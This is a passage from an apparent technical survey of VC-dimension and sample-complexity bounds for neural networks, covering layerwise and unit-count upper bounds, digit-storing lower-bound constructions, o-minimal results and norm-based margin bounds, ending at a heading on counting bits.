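V appears on both sides, but on the right only inside a logarithm, so the inequality must fail once V is large enough. It fails for every V above

L + S·log₂(4eR·log₂(2eR)),

and this is the explicit upper bound. To check it, call this value V₀. The ratio V₀/S is at most 2·log₂(2eR), and substituting this into the right-hand side gives V₀ again. So at V₀ the right-hand side is no larger than the left, and beyond V₀ the left-hand side grows faster. The estimate for V₀/S requires 2eR to be at least 16. Three units are enough for that, since 2e·3 is about 16.3.

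S is at most LW, and R is at most LU. Since L and U are both at most W, the bound is O(WL log W). If the activation has p breakpoints instead of one, each hidden layer has p times as many polynomials, which multiplies R by p inside the logarithms and leaves the rest of the bound unchanged.

For the nine-parameter network at the start of this report, S = 6 + 9 = 15 and R = 2 + 2 = 4, so the VC dimension is at most 115. Goldberg and Jerrum's theorem gave 144. The improvement over earlier bounds is bigger in larger networks. For a network with a million parameters, ten layers and 3,000 units with two breakpoints each, the 1998 bound was about 965 million, and the new bound is at most 235 million, however the parameters are distributed across the layers.

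### Effective depth

Bartlett and colleagues call the ratio S/W the effective depth, L̄. The bound is then O(L̄W log U).

The sum S counts each parameter in layer j L − j + 1 times, once for its own layer and once for each later layer. Effective depth is therefore the average, over all parameters, of the number of layers from the parameter to the output, including the parameter's own layer. It is about L/2 when the parameters are spread evenly over many layers.

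The repeated counting comes from the cutting procedure. A first-layer weight affects the sums in every later layer, so each later layer can separate settings that differ only in that weight. A weight of the output unit affects only the last set of cuts.

The position of parameters can matter a lot. If a million inputs are added to a network with ten layers and a thousand parameters, and they all feed the output unit directly, the effective depth is about 1 and the bound is of order W log U, as for a network of threshold units. If they all feed one unit in the first layer instead, the effective depth is about 10 and the bound is about ten times as large. A larger upper bound does not by itself prove that the second network can shatter more points. But the digit-extracting networks of 1998 have this second shape, with all their stored weights at the start, so parameters near the input do add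 more capacity than parameters near the output when suitable layers follow them. Bartlett and colleagues state that nobody had observed this before.

### A network with 21,401 parameters

In a fully connected network with 10 inputs, three hidden layers of 100 ReLU units each, and one output, each first-layer unit has 10 weights and a bias, and each later unit has 100 weights and a bias.

| Layer i | Units kᵢ | Parameters in the layer | Parameters so far, Wᵢ | i × kᵢ |
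|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 × 11 = 1,100 | 1,100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 × 101 = 10,100 | 11,200 | 200 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 × 101 = 10,100 | 21,300 | 300 |
| 4 (output) | 1 | 101 | 21,401 | 4 |
| Sum | 301 | W = 21,401 | S = 55,001 | R = 604 |

The effective depth is 55,001/21,401, or about 2.57. The rest is arithmetic:

- 2eR ≈ 3,284, and its base-2 logarithm is about 11.68.
- 4eR × 11.68 ≈ 76,700, and its base-2 logarithm is about 16.23.
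- 4 + 55,001 × 16.23 ≈ 893,000.

So this network cannot shatter any set of more than about 893,000 points, which is 42 points per parameter. Using the ordinary depth of 4 instead of the effective depth would raise the bound to about 1.39 million.

The step with the two means simplifies the calculation but loosens the bound. If we skip it and solve the original product numerically, the bound drops from 893,000 to about 742,000. The proof also counts regions instead of labellings, and many regions may share a labelling, as three of the six did in the two-parameter example. The theorem gives only an upper limit for each architecture, so it doesn't show how far the true VC dimension of this network lies below the bound.

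If the network has 1,000 inputs instead of 10, the first layer grows to 100,100 parameters, W to 120,401 and S to 451,001. The effective depth rises to 3.75 because all the added parameters are in the first layer, where each counts four times in S. The bound becomes about 7.3 million, or 61 points per parameter.

The bound for the pseudodimension is almost the same. In the 2019 journal version, Bartlett and colleagues corrected their claim that the two dimensions are equal. The pseudodimension is at most the VC dimension of a certain network with one more parameter and one more layer. Achour and colleagues' construction needs no extra layer. Its new weight counts once, which raises S to 55,002 and increases the bound by 16.

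### Activations that jump or curve

A threshold unit has two constant pieces. Inside a region of the weight space, its output for a given input is therefore a fixed number, 0 or 1, whatever the exact weights. The sums entering the next layer are then linear in that layer's own parameters, and all earlier parameters have dropped out. Each parameter counts once, the exponents add up to W instead of L̄W, and the bound becomes

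V ≤ L + W·log₂(4eU·log₂(2eU)).

With threshold units in place of the ReLUs, the bound loses its factor of L and becomes O(W log U), the same order that Baum and Haussler had found by counting unit by unit. The network with 21,401 parameters then has a VC dimension of at most about 323,000. Because a threshold unit jumps at its breakpoint, it matters which of the two pieces contains that point. *Lecture notes theory deep learning* handles this by reversing the sign of a polynomial where necessary. This isn't needed for a ReLU, because its two pieces agree at the breakpoint.

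With curved pieces, the degree grows much faster. The squared ReLU, max(0, x)², doubles the degree of whatever enters it, and the weights of the next layer then add one. The sums entering successive layers have degrees 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. The logarithm of the degree is now proportional to the depth, as in the 1998 proof. For pieces of degree d, this leads to a bound of order

L̄W log U + L̄WL log d,

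where the second term has an additional factor L. In a shallow network the difference is slight: with squared ReLUs, the bound for the example rises from 893,000 to about 962,000. In a network with hundreds of layers the second term takes over.

### Counting by units instead of layers

In very deep and narrow networks, where L is proportional to W, the layerwise bound gives W² log W, which is weaker than the W² that Goldberg and Jerrum had already proved. Bartlett and colleagues close this gap with a second bound, O(WU), which has no logarithm. They prove it using Goldberg and Jerrum's formulas of polynomial inequalities.

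They illustrate it with a toy network that has one input x, two hidden ReLU units and no biases:

y = w₃·max(0, w₁x) + w₄·max(0, w₂x).

As in the nine-parameter network, the inequality that decides the label depends on which hidden units are active.

| w₁x > 0? | w₂x > 0? | The label is 1 when |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | never, since y = 0 |
| yes | no | w₃w₁x > 0 |
| no | yes | w₄w₂x > 0 |
| yes | yes | w₃w₁x + w₄w₂x > 0 |

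The formula contains five different inequalities, of degree at most 2 in the four weights. By Goldberg and Jerrum's theorem, the VC dimension is at most 2·4·log₂(8e·2·5), which is about 62. The true VC dimension is 2, because the network can label x = 1 and x = −1 independently, but it always gives two inputs of the same sign the same label and always labels x = 0 with 0. The method gives a loose bound for tiny networks, but it is useful for how that bound grows with network size.

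For a general ReLU network, take the units in Baum and Haussler's order, each after the units that feed it. One inequality determines whether the first unit is active. For the second unit we need two, one for each state of the first, and for the third unit four. The last of the U units is the output, and its sign takes up to 2^(U−1) inequalities. In total there are at most 2^U − 1, each of degree at most L, so that

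V ≤ 2W·log₂(8eL·2^U) = 2WU + 2W·log₂(8eL).

This bound is O(WU), since L is at most U. A network's computation branches only at its units, and there are usually far fewer units than weights. Goldberg and Jerrum had allowed it to branch at any step, and the number of steps is proportional to W.

For the network with 21,401 parameters and 301 units, the formula gives about 13 million, which is much worse than 893,000. It does better when each layer has only a few units. A network with two inputs, 999 hidden layers of two ReLU units each, and one output has 5,997 parameters. Its layerwise bound is about 84 million, and its bound by units is about 24 million. Bartlett and colleagues show that WU is the correct order for some ReLU networks, so no general bound in terms of W and U alone can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

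The bound based on the number of units, U, also holds for curved activations, because the logarithm of the polynomial degree is then at most proportional to U. For these activations, it is better than the old WL² term whenever the network has fewer units per layer, on average, than layers. It is never worse than W² by more than a constant factor.

### Width and depth

People who design networks usually choose a width and a depth, and the number of parameters follows. A fully connected network with N units in each hidden layer, L layers and no more than about N inputs has on the order of N²L parameters and NL units. Substituting these into the two bounds gives orders of

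N²L²·log(NL) from the count by layers, and N³L² from the count by units.

*Optimal Approximation Rate of ReLU Networks in terms of Width and Depth* (2021) uses the smaller of the two bounds to show a limit on how accurately such networks can approximate continuous functions. The second bound is smaller only when N is below about log(NL). According to *Optimal Approximation Rates for Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2022), the first is more useful for a fixed depth and a large width, and the second for a fixed width and a large depth. The VC dimension reaches the order W² of Goldberg and Jerrum's bound only in networks of bounded width.

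Ignoring the logarithm, doubling either the width or the depth roughly quadruples the first bound. Doubling the width also quadruples the number of parameters, so the bound per parameter hardly changes. Doubling the depth only doubles the number of parameters, so the bound per parameter roughly doubles.

All these bounds concern one fixed architecture, as *Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks* (2024) points out, whereas approximation theorems often allow every network up to a certain size. The bounds can be extended to such a class by counting the architectures in it. If a class is the union of M smaller ones, its growth function is at most M times the largest of theirs, so the logarithm of the growth function increases by at most log₂ M. There are fewer than N^L ways to choose up to L − 1 hidden layers with widths between 1 and N, so the increase is at most L·log₂ N, which is negligible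 next to N²L². If training may choose which W connections to keep in a larger network with U units and q inputs, the increase is at most about 2W·log₂(U + q). This is no larger in order than the bound itself, as long as q is not enormous compared with U.

The product of width N and depth L also governs a harder task than shattering. To shatter n points, a network has to fit every labelling of some set of n points. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, require it to fit every set of n points in the unit ball that lie at least δ apart, with any labels from 1 to C. For a fixed input dimension, they prove that N²L² must be at least of order n·log C/(log n + log C). They also construct networks that achieve this with N²L² of order n, for suitable widths and depths, if 1/δ and C grow no faster than a power of n. Up to constants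 and logarithms, fitting a million such points takes a network whose width times depth is about a thousand.

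## The lower bound: networks that store labels in their weights

The upper bound of order WL log W holds for every piecewise linear network, but the true VC dimension could still be much smaller. To rule this out, it is enough to find one network of each size that shatters nearly as many points as the bound allows. Bartlett and colleagues built such networks from ReLUs alone. They proved that there is a constant C such that, whenever W > CL > C², some ReLU network with at most W parameters and at most L layers has a VC dimension of at least

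WL·log(W/L)/C.

These networks store labels in the binary digits of their weights, as the 1998 networks do, but they extract several digits at a time instead of one.

### Reading digits in blocks

The construction has three whole numbers we can choose. In the theorem's notation, n is the number of stored weights (elsewhere, n is the number of training examples), m is the number of binary digits in each weight, and r is the number of digits the network reads at a time.

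As in the 1998 construction, the first part of an input selects a stored weight and the second part selects one of that weight's digits. Each part is a unit vector, a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The first has n entries and the second has m, so there are nm possible inputs, and a network that can look up any digit shatters the whole set.

Selecting the weight takes a single unit, which multiplies the entries of the first vector by the stored weights and adds up the results.

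To find the first r digits of a number between 0 and 1, it is enough to know which of 2^r equal intervals contains it. For r = 2 the intervals are quarters, and a number in the third quarter, for example, starts with the digits 10. The network has one detector for each interval. For an interval from s to t, the detector computes

max(0, 1 − max(0, (s − x)/ε)) + max(0, 1 − max(0, (x − t)/ε)) − 1.

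The first term is 1 if x is at least s, and 0 if x is at most s − ε. The second term is 1 if x is at most t, and 0 if x is at least t + ε. The detector therefore outputs 1 between s and t, and 0 for any x more than ε outside the interval. Less than ε outside the interval, its output is a fraction, so ε must be small enough that no stored number falls there. Two different m-digit numbers are at least 2⁻ᵐ apart, so it is enough to set ε = 2⁻ᵐ⁻² and let t be the last m-digit number in the interval. Each detector takes three layers, five units and eleven parameters.

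Exactly one of the 2^r detectors outputs 1. The next layer computes each digit by summing some of the detectors' outputs. For r = 2, the first digit is the sum of the outputs for the third and fourth quarters, and the second digit is the sum of those for the second and fourth. A fifth layer removes these digits and shifts the rest to the front by computing 4c minus twice the first digit minus the second, where c is the current number. The steps for the stored binary weight 0.10110100 (0.703125 in decimal) are as follows.

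| Block | c in binary | c in decimal | Quarter | Digits | Next c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10110100 | 0.703125 | third | 10 | 0.8125 |
| 2 | 0.110100 | 0.8125 | fourth | 11 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.0100 | 0.25 | second | 01 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0 | first | 00 | 0 |

Two more layers return the wanted digit as in the 1998 construction, but with a ReLU instead of a threshold unit at each position. The ReLU computes max(0, digit + entry − 1), which is 1 only if the digit and the matching entry of the second vector are both 1. Connections that skip layers carry digits from the early blocks to these units.

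### A network with 1,266 parameters

Let k be m/r, rounded up, which is the number of blocks. The whole network has 3 + 5k layers and

2 + n + 4m + k·((11 + r)·2^r + 2r + 2)

parameters, and it shatters at least nm points. With r = 2, m = 8 and n = 1000, there are four blocks.

| Part | Layers | Units | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting the stored weight | 1 | 1 | 1,001 |
| Four blocks of two digits | 20 | 92 | 232 |
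| Returning the wanted digit | 2 | 9 | 33 |
| Total | 23 | 102 | 1,266 |

The network shatters at least 8,000 points, more than six per parameter. With r = 1, it would need 43 layers and 1,258 parameters to shatter the same points, so reading two digits at a time uses 20 fewer layers and adds only eight parameters.

Nearly four fifths of the parameters are in the first layer, so the effective depth is about 20.6, close to the maximum of 23. The explicit upper bound from the previous section is about 452,000 for this network. This is 56 times the lower bound, even though the two bounds grow at nearly the same rate.

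The logarithm comes from choosing r well. A network limited to a million parameters and 103 layers has enough layers for 20 blocks. Increasing r by one adds 20 digits to every stored weight, but it also roughly doubles the number of parameters in the blocks, which leaves fewer for storage.

| Digits per block, r | Digits per weight, m | Parameters in the blocks | Stored weights, n | Points shattered, nm |
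|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 560 | 999,358 | 20 million |
| 4 | 80 | 5,000 | 994,678 | 80 million |
| 8 | 160 | 97,640 | 901,718 | 144 million |
| 10 | 200 | 430,520 | 568,678 | 114 million |
| 11 | 220 | 901,600 | 97,518 | 21 million |

Extra digits require few additional parameters until the detectors take up a noticeable share of the total, which happens when 2^r is roughly W/L. So r can grow in proportion to log(W/L). Bartlett and colleagues set r to half of log₂(W/L) and m to rL/8. When W/L is large, nearly all parameters are then stored weights, and the network shatters about WL·log₂(W/L)/16 points. The stored weights must be very precise, with 160 binary digits for the best network in the table.

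Reading one digit at a time (r = 1) shows that the upper bound of O(WU), which comes from counting units instead of layers, is tight up to a constant. The network then has n + 32m + 2 parameters and 13m + 2 units. If n = 32m, then W is about 64m and U is about 13m, and the network shatters 32m² points, or about WU/26. Larger values of n give the same result for networks with many more parameters per unit.

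### A limit on reading digits

A better way of reading digits would raise the lower bound further, but Bartlett and colleagues showed that the possible gain is at most a constant factor. Their argument concerns the last digit. If we multiply an m-digit binary fraction by 2ᵐ, we get a whole number, and the last digit is 1 exactly when this number is odd. A network that can look up every digit can therefore also compute the parity of every whole number from 0 to 2ᵐ − 1. They proved that a piecewise linear network can do this, even with errors of just under 1/2, only if

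m = O(L·log(W/L)).

The proof counts the straight pieces in the graph of the output, as a function of the single number x that enters the network.

1. As x runs from 0 to 2ᵐ − 1, the parity changes 2ᵐ − 1 times, and the output has to cross the height 1/2 each time. A straight piece that is not flat can cross it only once, so the graph needs at least 2ᵐ − 1 pieces.
2. A weighted sum of several units can bend only where one of them bends. Applying a ReLU to the sum adds at most one new bend per piece, at the point where the piece crosses zero. One layer therefore multiplies the number of pieces by at most a constant times the number of connections entering it.
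3. With a fixed total number of connections, the product over all layers is largest when the connections are spread evenly. For ReLUs this gives at most (24W/L)^L pieces, and hence m ≤ L·log₂(26W/L).

A network has only W weights, so it can shatter at most on the order of WL log(W/L) points by storing and reading digits. The constants leave a gap between this limit and the construction. For 23 layers and 1,266 parameters, the limit is 241 digits per weight, while the network above reads eight. The theorem does not cover networks that shatter points in other ways, so it does not lower the upper bound on the VC dimension.

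The same count shows how much depth can matter for a single function. A ReLU network with 30 layers needs more than 1.2 billion parameters to compute the parity of 900-digit binary numbers. Matus Telgarsky showed in 2016 that if the depth can grow with the number of digits, the number of parameters only has to grow in proportion to the number of digits. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limit on how many bits of a real number transformers can access.

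### What is known for each activation

The table gives the orders of growth of the best known bounds. The upper bound holds for every network of the given size, while the lower bound is guaranteed only for some network of that size.

| Activation | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Constant pieces (threshold) | W log W | W log W |
| Linear pieces (ReLU) | WL log(W/L) | WL log W, and WU |
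| Polynomial pieces (squared ReLU) | WL log(W/L) | WL² + WL log W, and WU |
| Sigmoidal | W² | W²U² |

For threshold networks, the upper and lower bounds have the same order. For piecewise linear networks, they differ only in that the upper bound has a factor of log W where the lower bound has log(W/L). If L is at most W^0.99, log(W/L) is at least a hundredth of log W, so the bounds still have the same order. They also agree when L is proportional to W, because Goldberg and Jerrum's upper bound of W² then matches the lower bound. A gap remains only between these two cases, when L is nearly as large as W. It is widest when L is about W/log W, where the bounds differ by a factor of about log W/log log W. For a network with a million parameters, the widest gap occurs at about 50,000 layers and is a factor of less than 5.

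For networks of ordinary depth, the constants matter more than the logarithms. The network above has a million parameters and 103 layers, and it shatters 144 million points. The explicit upper bound is about 2.8 billion, 19 times as much, and the two logarithms account for only a factor of 1.5 in that ratio.

The networks behind these lower bounds keep most of their parameters at the input, but reading digits doesn't require this. Yang and Yang's networks for well-separated points also read digits in groups, and they trade width against depth. For suitable widths and depths, these networks shatter a number of points within a logarithmic factor of the upper bound for their shape.

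The gap is larger for activation functions with curved pieces. Ignoring logarithms, the upper bound exceeds the lower by a factor of up to L, or by the average number of units per layer if that is smaller. Nobody has shown that a network can use the high degree of its polynomials, which produces the WL² term in the upper bound, to shatter more points.

Bartlett and colleagues wrote that closing this gap will require a technique other than reading digits. Their parity theorem, which they state for linear pieces, does not imply this. They also prove a version for pieces of degree d, where the limit on m has an additional term of about (L²/2)·log₂ d. Stored weights with that many readable digits would be enough to reach the upper bound. Their count does not establish whether any network with L layers can read on the order of L² digits.

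The gap between the known upper and lower bounds is largest for sigmoidal units. Marek Karpinski and Angus Macintyre published an upper bound of order W²U² in 1997. Warren's bound does not apply to these units because their outputs contain exponentials of the parameters, so the proof uses Askold Khovanskii's more general results on equations with exponentials. Koiran and Sontag proved a lower bound of W². Since U can be of order W, the true growth rate for sigmoidal networks could lie anywhere between W² and W⁴. For networks with one hidden layer, Huang and Li report a lower bound of only W log W, and a VC dimension close to W, up to logarithmic factors, if the inputs are also bounded whole numbers.

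This gap affects a problem in circuit complexity. The selection function takes M bits and an address, and returns the bit at that address. Suppose a network with U units computes it. If we fix the M bits, they add a constant to the sum entering each unit, so choosing the bits amounts to choosing U biases. With all other weights fixed, these U biases can produce every labelling of the M addresses. For sigmoidal units, Karpinski and Macintyre's bound then gives M = O(U²·U²) = O(U⁴), so U must be at least of order M^(1/4). For ReLUs, the WU bound gives M = O(U²), so U must be at least of order √M, and Koiran constructed ReLU networks of that size.

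*New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (November 2026) still gives M^(1/4) as the best earlier lower bound for sigmoidal networks with unrestricted weights, and improves it to M/log M for networks with one hidden layer. It also shows that some tasks need far fewer sigmoidal units than ReLUs. For example, deciding whether two lists of M bits are both 1 in an odd number of positions takes about √M sigmoidal units, up to logarithmic factors, but at least on the order of M/log M ReLUs.

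No published proof appears to have closed any of these gaps by early December 2026. In June, Yang and colleagues stated the same bounds for threshold and ReLU networks and described the VC dimension of feed-forward networks as well understood. In October, Ni and colleagues still used upper bounds of order W² and L²W log W for powers of the ReLU. Altunören (2026), in *Combinatorial Capacity of modReLU Complex Networks*, studied complex-valued networks whose activation applies a ReLU to a number's magnitude and keeps its direction. The paper's lower bound is WL log(W/L), taken from real ReLU networks, and its upper bound is W² log W. Altunören calls closing this gap an open problem.

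AI systems have recently settled many old questions in neighbouring fields, so a proof by an AI would not be surprising here. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's site, lists 103 groups of results by an unreleased OpenAI model, mostly in theoretical computer science, combinatorics and logic. None of their titles mentions the VC dimension of neural networks, but the list dates from 7 October and covers only part of the full collection.

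### Finite sample complexity for almost any network

Modern networks may also contain components that are not in the table, such as softmax attention, normalisation layers and smooth activations like GELU. Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues (2026) proved in *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure* that networks built from all the usual components have finite VC dimension. Their theorem uses o-minimality, a concept from mathematical logic.

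A structure is a collection of sets, in any number of dimensions. It contains all sets that polynomial equations and inequalities can describe, the graphs of chosen other functions, such as the exponential, and everything that unions, complements, products and projections can produce from these sets. The structure is o-minimal if every set on the real line that belongs to it consists of finitely many points and intervals. A function is definable in the structure if its graph belongs to the collection.

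Alex Wilkie proved in the 1990s that adding the exponential function preserves this property. Adding the sine function on the whole line destroys it, because the sine is zero at infinitely many separate points. The same behaviour gives the one-parameter sine class its infinite VC dimension.

Classes with one parameter show why o-minimality prevents the shattering of arbitrarily large sets. For a given input, the parameter values that produce the label 1 form finitely many points and intervals. In an o-minimal structure, these have at most B endpoints, where B is the same for all inputs. The endpoints for v inputs, at most Bv in total, divide the parameter line into at most 2Bv + 1 parts, counting each endpoint as a part. No label changes within a part, so the class produces at most 2Bv + 1 labellings, which is less than 2^v once v is large enough. With B = 2, for example, it produces at most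 21 of the 32 possible labellings of five inputs, so its VC dimension is at most 4. With more parameters, the line becomes a higher-dimensional space, as in the proof with Warren's bound.

Combining definable functions gives another definable function, so it is enough to check the components of a network one by one. Kratsios and colleagues do this for the sigmoid, the common approximation of GELU, softmax attention, normalisation and pooling, among others. For any fixed feed-forward architecture built from such components, training error and true error are within ε of each other for all parameter settings at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of training examples is at least

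C·(K + log(1/δ))/ε².

Here C is a universal constant, and K depends only on the architecture. The weights can be arbitrarily large. A similar statement holds for regression if the loss is definable and bounded.

The entire architecture must be fixed, including the length of the input sequence. Recurrent networks, which feed their outputs back in as inputs, are covered only for a fixed number of steps. Sine functions are allowed only on a bounded range, which permits the usual sinusoidal encodings of word positions but excludes a sine unit with an unbounded trainable frequency.

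Logicians had long known that definable families of this kind have finite VC dimension, as *Fast approximation and learning of binary classification tasks in o-minimal structures* (2026) recounts, and Karpinski and Macintyre's polynomial bounds already covered sigmoidal networks. Kratsios and colleagues add a single theorem for all the common components, in place of a separate proof for each architecture. They conclude that finite sample complexity is too coarse to distinguish standard architectures.

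The theorem gives no value for K, so it doesn't determine how many examples a particular network needs. For a ReLU network, K can be of order WL log W, by the upper bound in the previous section. For other components, K requires a separate argument, and the resulting bounds can be far apart. For example, Dooley and colleagues' bounds for softmax transformers with real-valued inputs range from the input length to its fourth power.

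## When the size and precision of the weights are limited

The bounds so far hold for weights of any size and precision, and the networks that come near them use large, precise weights. In the eight-digit storage network of the previous section, for example, each detector multiplies its input by 1,024, and the signal passes through four successive sets of detectors. If we limit the size of the weights, or the number of digits in each, a large network may need far fewer examples than its parameter count suggests.

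### Margins and the fat-shattering dimension

The margin of a classifier on an example measures how far the output lies on the correct side of zero. It equals the output if the label is 1 and minus the output if the label is 0. With more than two classes, the margin is the output for the correct class minus the largest of the other outputs.

The fat-shattering dimension, which Michael Kearns and Robert Schapire introduced around 1990, adds a margin to the definition of the pseudodimension. A class fat-shatters a set of points at scale γ if each point can be assigned a fixed threshold so that, for every labelling of the points with 0s and 1s, some function in the class is at least γ above the threshold at every point labelled 1 and at least γ below it at every point labelled 0. The dimension at scale γ is the size of the largest such set. It is never larger than the pseudodimension and can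 be much smaller.

Linear functions w·x show why. Let the weight vector w have length at most M and the inputs length at most B, and suppose that the class fat-shatters n points at scale γ. Give each point a sign, +1 or −1. Some function lies γ above the thresholds at the positive points and γ below them at the negative points, and another function does the reverse. If their weight vectors are w and w′, their outputs differ by at least 2γ at every point, in the direction of its sign. The product of w − w′ with the sum of the signed points is therefore at least 2γn. The vector w − w′ has length at most 2M. For some choice of signs the sum has length at most B√n, because its squared length, averaged over all choices, equals the sum of the points' squared lengths. Hence 2MB√n ≥ 2γn, or

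n ≤ (MB/γ)².

This bound does not depend on the number of inputs. With M = 10, B = 1 and γ = 1, the class fat-shatters at most 100 points, even if it has a million inputs and a VC dimension of about a million.

Peter Bartlett turned this idea into a theorem about networks in a 1996 conference paper and a longer article in 1998. With high probability, every function in a class has a true error of at most the share of training examples with margin below γ, plus a term of order √(d/n), where d is the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ/16 and the order ignores logarithms. For a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, where the absolute values of the weights entering each unit add up to at most A, the second term is of order

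A³·√(log q/n).

The bound does not depend on the number of hidden units, but it grows quickly with the size of the weights, and doubling A multiplies the number of examples by 64. *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (Sellke, 2023) notes that Bartlett had a practical reason to study small weights, since common training methods such as early stopping and weight decay, which penalises large weights, tend to keep them small.

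### A bound for deep networks, term by term

In a deep network each layer can stretch the output of the one before. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, used it to prove the best-known bound of this kind. For ReLU networks without biases, with high probability and for every γ at once, the true error is at most the share of training examples with margin at most γ, plus a small term for the chance of failure, plus a term of order

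(B/(γ√n)) · s₁s₂…s_L · ((t₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (t_L/s_L)^(2/3))^(3/2),

ignoring logarithms of n and of the width. B is now the largest length of an input, and sᵢ is the spectral norm of the weight matrix in layer i. To find tᵢ, subtract a reference matrix from the weight matrix, take the length of each unit's vector of incoming weights in the difference, and add up these lengths.

- The product s₁s₂…s_L limits how fast the output can change when the input moves, because a ReLU never increases the distance between two values.
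- The margin γ has to be large compared with that product. Multiplying the last layer by ten makes every margin ten times as large without changing a single prediction, and it multiplies s_L by ten as well, so the bound stays the same. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), as a thesis on these bounds, shows that a margin bound without such a correction is invalid.
- The last factor depends on how many directions each layer uses and how far its weights are from the reference matrix. The reference must be fixed before seeing the data. It can be zero, the initial weights, or, for networks whose layers make small changes to their input, the identity.

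The proof counts functions up to a tolerance, as in the argument for the pseudodimension. It replaces each weight matrix with a nearby one from a finite list. Later layers multiply an error made in one layer by at most the product of their spectral norms, so the early layers need finer lists. The number of possible networks is the product of the lengths of the lists, and the logarithm of that number gives the bound.

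Neither the number of parameters nor the number of layers appears in the formula, but both can enter through the norms. In a network with L layers of N units whose matrices only rotate their input, every sᵢ is 1 and, with zero as the reference, every tᵢ is N. The last factor is then N·L^(3/2), so the number of examples the norm bound requires grows as N²L³. The VC bound for the same network grows only as N²L², up to a logarithmic factor. The norm bound is better if the weights have more structure. If each matrix maps all inputs onto a single direction and sᵢ is still 1, tᵢ is at most √N, and the number of examples grows at most as NL³.

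### Removing the dependence on depth

A chain of ReLU units with one unit per layer can compute only what a single unit can, however long the chain is. In *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017) therefore looked for bounds that depend little or not at all on depth when the norms are fixed. They measured each layer by its Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, and the class of functions by its Rademacher complexity. To compute this complexity, one assigns random signs to the n inputs, finds the function in the class whose outputs best match the signs, and averages the match over all choices of signs.

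An earlier proof by Behnam Neyshabur, Ryota Tomioka and Nathan Srebro removed one layer at a time. Removing a layer costs a factor of its Frobenius norm, Fᵢ, and another factor of 2 for the ReLU, so ten layers cost a factor of 1,024 on top of the norms. Golowich and colleagues applied the same steps to an exponential of the match and took the logarithm at the end. The logarithm turns 2^L into L·ln 2, and a good choice of the constant in the exponent reduces this to its square root. The Rademacher complexity is then at most

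B·(√(2L·ln 2) + 1)·F₁F₂…F_L/√n.

For ten layers the extra factor is 4.7 instead of 1,024. The same paper also gives a version that does not depend on depth, but it falls only as n^(−1/4).

Sellke removed the √L in most cases without slowing the decay. The proof uses the fact that the spectral norm is usually well below the Frobenius norm. If the spectral norm is half the Frobenius norm in every layer, the general form of Sellke's theorem replaces the depth factor with 10 at any depth. With these constants, the improvement starts to matter at 50 to 60 layers.

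### What the norm products cost

These bounds are independent of size only if the product of the norms stays fixed, and in practice it usually grows with depth. Golowich and colleagues note that a Frobenius norm of 2 in each layer gives a product of 2^L over L layers. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) shows that keeping the spectral norms at 1 doesn't prevent this growth. If each layer's matrix has r singular values equal to 1 and the rest equal to zero, its Frobenius norm is √r. The number of examples depends on the square of the product of these norms, which is r^L.

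The network with 21,401 parameters from the section on the upper bound has three hidden layers of 100 units. If its weight matrices are of this kind and have the largest possible ranks, the squared product is 10 × 100 × 100 × 1 = 100,000, which is within a factor of ten of the network's VC bound of 893,000. With ten hidden layers, the squared product is 10¹⁹, while the VC bound is about 11 million.

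In general, no proof can remove the product of the norm limits. Golowich and colleagues showed that some classes with given norm limits have a Rademacher complexity of at least this product times B/√n, up to a constant. If only the spectral norms are limited, this lower bound grows by a factor of the square root of the width. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) gives a bound independent of width that needs a Frobenius limit only on the first layer. But it builds on a result for one-layer predictors in which the number of examples is exponential in the square of the norm divided by the error.

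These lower bounds concern the worst network within the limits. A layer may stretch real inputs much less than its norm allows, because the inputs may never point in the direction the layer stretches most. *Brownian Heads for Deep ReLU Representations* (Mohammadigohari and Mücke, 2026) therefore uses the average size of the activations on the sample. This gives an exact order of growth when the hidden layers are fixed and followed by a particular kind of trainable output. Choosing the hidden layers using the same sample adds a separate term to the bound, which can be large even if the activations stay small.

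Other recent work measures how far the weights move during training. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) studies networks whose weights are close to their initial values. Its bound has no explicit dependence on depth, whereas earlier bounds were usually exponential in depth. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) gives bounds for networks with one hidden layer that use the weights' distance from their initial values instead of their size. This distance can be much smaller than the size.

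No single bound is best for every network, but Ledent and colleagues derive one that combines the advantages of counting parameters and measuring norms. Deep networks often end up with weight matrices of approximately low rank, in which a few directions account for most of what the matrix does. If every matrix has rank r, their bound requires on the order of NrL² examples, ignoring logarithms. This is smaller than the VC bound by a factor of N/r, which is 100 for a width of 1,000 and a rank of 10.

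Real matrices are rarely of exactly low rank, so the bound uses the sum of the stretching factors raised to a power p. For p near 0 this sum is close to the rank, and for p = 2 it is the squared Frobenius norm. The number of examples now scales with the product of spectral norms raised to the power 2p/(p + 2). If the product is a million, it multiplies the number of examples by 10¹² in the 2017 bound, but by less than 4 in this bound when p = 0.1. The bound holds for all p at once, so we can choose the best value for each layer after training.

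Limiting each weight separately has much less effect than limiting the norms, because an N × N matrix with small entries can still have a norm of order N. Nagler (2026), in *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks*, compares classes by the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate every member of the class to a given accuracy. At the accuracies relevant to that paper, this logarithm is of order N²L²·log(NA), where A is now the largest weight allowed. Raising A from 1 to N only doubles log(NA).

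### Counting bits

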